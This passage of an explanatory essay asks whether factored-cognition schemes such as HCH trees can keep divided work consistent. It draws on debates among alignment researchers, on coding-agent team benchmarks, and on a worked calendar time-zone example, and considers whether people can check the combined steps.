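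Wentworth, who said that his criticism was deliberately one-sided, relied more on examples from ordinary work. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expected an owner who was also an expert in contracts to write a better one than the two together. He had seen the same with product designers who could program. He accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide some work very well. But a safety plan based on dividing problems has to divide nearly all of them, and the plan can fail if a single important one can't be divided.

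A commenter who had designed laser equipment said ten people can do better than one because, in his experience, they constantly explain things to each other until their understanding of the project largely overlaps. He thought the project would collapse if a hundred people with a tenth of the time each replaced them.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted relay's difficulties before anyone played it. He expected a slowdown of more than fifty times on a puzzle that might take one person five hours, which would require over 1,500 players. He was still hopeful about trees, because copies of one worker should have less office politics and could all use a good procedure for working together once it had been designed. Wei Dai, who was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, pointed out that economists trace most of the inefficiency of organisations to people's differing interests.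 He asked why coordination would still fail if everyone wanted the same thing and labour was free.

Wentworth answered that the start-ups of about 20 people where he had worked had plenty of coordination problems, even though people there broadly wanted the same thing. He thought the main difficulty was getting information to the right person. He accepted Shah's point about procedures, but said that if so much depended on it, people should be testing it.

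Coding teams now provide some of that test, although none of the three was writing about them. Agents running on one model are about as close as anyone has come to copies of one worker, and they have no careers or departments to protect. Yet the pairs in CooperBench did much worse than one agent. That favours Wentworth's explanation over Dai's, since differing interests can hardly explain why two agents overlooked a wrong default value. AECP also supports Shah's point about procedures, because it improved teams' results by replacing free messages with structured records, without changing the models or the division of work.

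### The case against trees, from software

The coding results suggest a more specific argument than Wentworth's. Coding agents can open the whole project and run it, they can often message each other, and some keep going for hours. They still lose decisions that nobody wrote down, such as when to round a price. A worker in a tree, by contrast, has one question and 15 minutes, and can't look at the neighbouring answers. If shared context is what keeps divided work consistent, a tree that removes nearly all of it should do worse. Alignment research presumably also contains more unwritten decisions than a Python library does, and has no hidden tests to expose a clash.

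A defender of the tree that Christiano and Ought describe can point to four of its features. Its workers return answers and don't edit shared work. A worker can see one answer before asking the next question. The ideal tree has a budget that no coding team could match. Its purpose is to produce work that people can check, so it may be worth using even if it performs worse.

### A weekly meeting at nine o'clock

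A hypothetical calendar program needs a file format for saved events. Two of the decisions, how to store times and how to store repeating events, affect each other.

Suppose two coding agents work in parallel. One writes the code that saves events, converting every time to UTC, the international standard, so that travelers see the right hour. The other writes the code for repeating events, which adds seven days to the saved time for each week. The changes are in different files, so they merge without a conflict, and each agent's tests pass. In January, when London time and UTC are the same, a user in London sets up a weekly meeting at 9:00. At the end of March the clocks go forward and the meeting moves to 10:00. One agent had treated a time as a fixed instant and the other as an hour on the wall clock, and neither had recorded its assumption anywhere except in code.

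Now suppose a tree of workers designs the format. The top worker asks one worker how to store times and another how to store repeating events. The answers are "convert everything to UTC" and "store the first occurrence and the number of days between repeats". These rules clash as before, but the top worker now has both in two short sentences, before anyone has written code. It may notice the clash, or it may ask a third worker whether the two rules can ever conflict. It can then ask again how to store repeating events, this time including the answer about times, and the reply might be to store them in local time with the name of the time zone.

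This process reveals a decision only if somebody thinks to ask about it or an answer happens to mention it. If nobody asks whether an event from 3 to 5 May includes the fifth, the finished description won't specify whether it does. If the top worker then gives that description to two people, one to write the code that saves events and one to write the display, they can disagree about the fifth just as two coding agents would.

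### Answers instead of edits

The sceptical argument is considerably weaker when workers make no shared edits, because much of the loss measured in ParallACT came from merging. Teams did much better when subagents gathered information and one agent wrote. Recursive Language Models, probably the closest working system to a question tree, also improved results on some long inputs but worsened them on others.

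Pointers bring part of the problem back. Suppose the calendar format grows to ten chapters, and ten workers each return a pointer to a different chapter. The parent, the worker that asked for them, can join the ten pointers into a single answer without opening any. If it does, no worker has read any two chapters together, and the result is as unchecked as a clean Git merge. The parent could assign other workers to compare the chapters, but it has to think of doing so.

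The workers in Christiano's version of HCH are also less isolated than people usually picture them. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, written by someone else, distinguishes a weak HCH, whose workers only ask and answer questions, from a strong HCH, whose workers can also message each other directly and write to a shared memory. Christiano means the strong one, and according to the FAQ he has no major disagreements with its explanation of his plans. The shared memory is for tasks that need accumulated knowledge, such as building a rocket when the person in the tree has never learned calculus. But workers who write to one memory can contradict each other there, as coding agents do in a shared codebase. Anyone who defends HCH on the grounds that its workers share no state is therefore defending the weak version, which has the most trouble with the textbook and the rocket.

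### Asking again

When a parent agent can ask follow-up questions, decisions that would have been made in parallel are made one after another. In ParallACT, taking turns recovered most of the loss from deciding in parallel, and a parent agent gets much the same benefit by including the first answer in its second question.

The parent's time is the limit, since using all 100 assistants in 15 minutes leaves nine seconds for each. If reading an answer and writing the next question takes a minute, the parent can ask about 15 questions in sequence and has to send the rest in batches, without seeing the earlier answers. A follow-up question goes to a new assistant, who doesn't know the reasons for the first answer unless the parent passes them on.

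The parent also has to notice that something is wrong, and the Jinja agents in CooperBench failed to do so even though they could see both defaults. Asking again works well when the parent can see a conflict, but not when the conflict is hidden in an answer.

### A million workers

With equal resources, most single agents matched or beat teams, but this doesn't count against the ideal tree, which has no resource limit. Ought was willing to describe impractically large computations because it planned to train models to imitate the results of whole subtrees without running them.

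A tree of a million workers could also run checks that no company would attempt. If the calendar format has 100 rules, there are 4,950 pairs of rules, and the tree could give each pair to a separate worker to check for conflicts. One of those workers would have a good chance of finding the moving meeting. Checking every set of three rules would take 161,700 workers, about 16% of the million.

Wentworth thought that size would make matters worse. An answer can be wrong and very persuasive, and each person who reads it may pass it further up, with no bad intention on anyone's part. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one answer in a million is so persuasive that every reader passes it on. The chance that a tree of 1,010,101 workers produces at least one is

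1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,010,101 ≈ 0.64

Shah replied that a tree far larger than any human bureaucracy could use strategies that no bureaucracy can. Wentworth countered that the problems of bureaucracies seem to grow with their size. Nobody has evidence from near that scale. In the small teams that Samway and colleagues tested, adding planners kept helping after adding coders no longer did. This is mildly encouraging for trees because the planners mostly answered questions.

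However, adding workers doesn't recover information that the parent leaves out of a question. Tran and Kiela's argument about messages applies to every handover in the tree. If the parent knows that all the meetings take place in one London office and doesn't mention it, even a million workers below it can only guess. The budget helps with searching and checking, which is a difference from coding teams, but the sceptical argument was mainly about missing context.

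### Steps that people can check

According to the last reply, a tree may perform worse but is still worth using. How large a loss in performance is acceptable depends partly on competition. A commenter on the relay trials pointed out that if divided systems are much less capable than others, developers will have strong incentives to build the others.

The coding results also raise doubts about the benefit. Even when ParallACT's agents could test their own halves, passing those tests was poor evidence that the halves fitted together. A tree offers some protection, because someone can inspect the step that combines the answers. But a person shown only the UTC rule or only the rule about repeats would approve it, so the inspector has to see both and have enough time to work out how they interact in March.

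In 2020 Ought published an experiment on this kind of checking. Participants judged arguments about film reviews, but each saw only one step of an argument and not the review itself. Together they could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, because arguing for a false claim sometimes required a step that was implausible on its own. An error that appears only when two reasonable steps are combined, like the one in the calendar, would be much harder to catch this way.

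Christiano himself wrote in 2023 that methods of this type were unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress. One obstacle is that a flawed argument can be so long that nobody can find the faulty step. He saw little sign yet that this was a practical problem for systems modestly more capable than people, and he regarded dividing tasks as part of the default approach to alignment at the AI companies. For such systems, the amount of overhead may matter more than whether there is any. AECP's teams used 46% more tokens than a single agent. Many developers would probably accept that increase for work that people can check, but very few would accept the fiftyfold slowdown that Shah predicted for relay.
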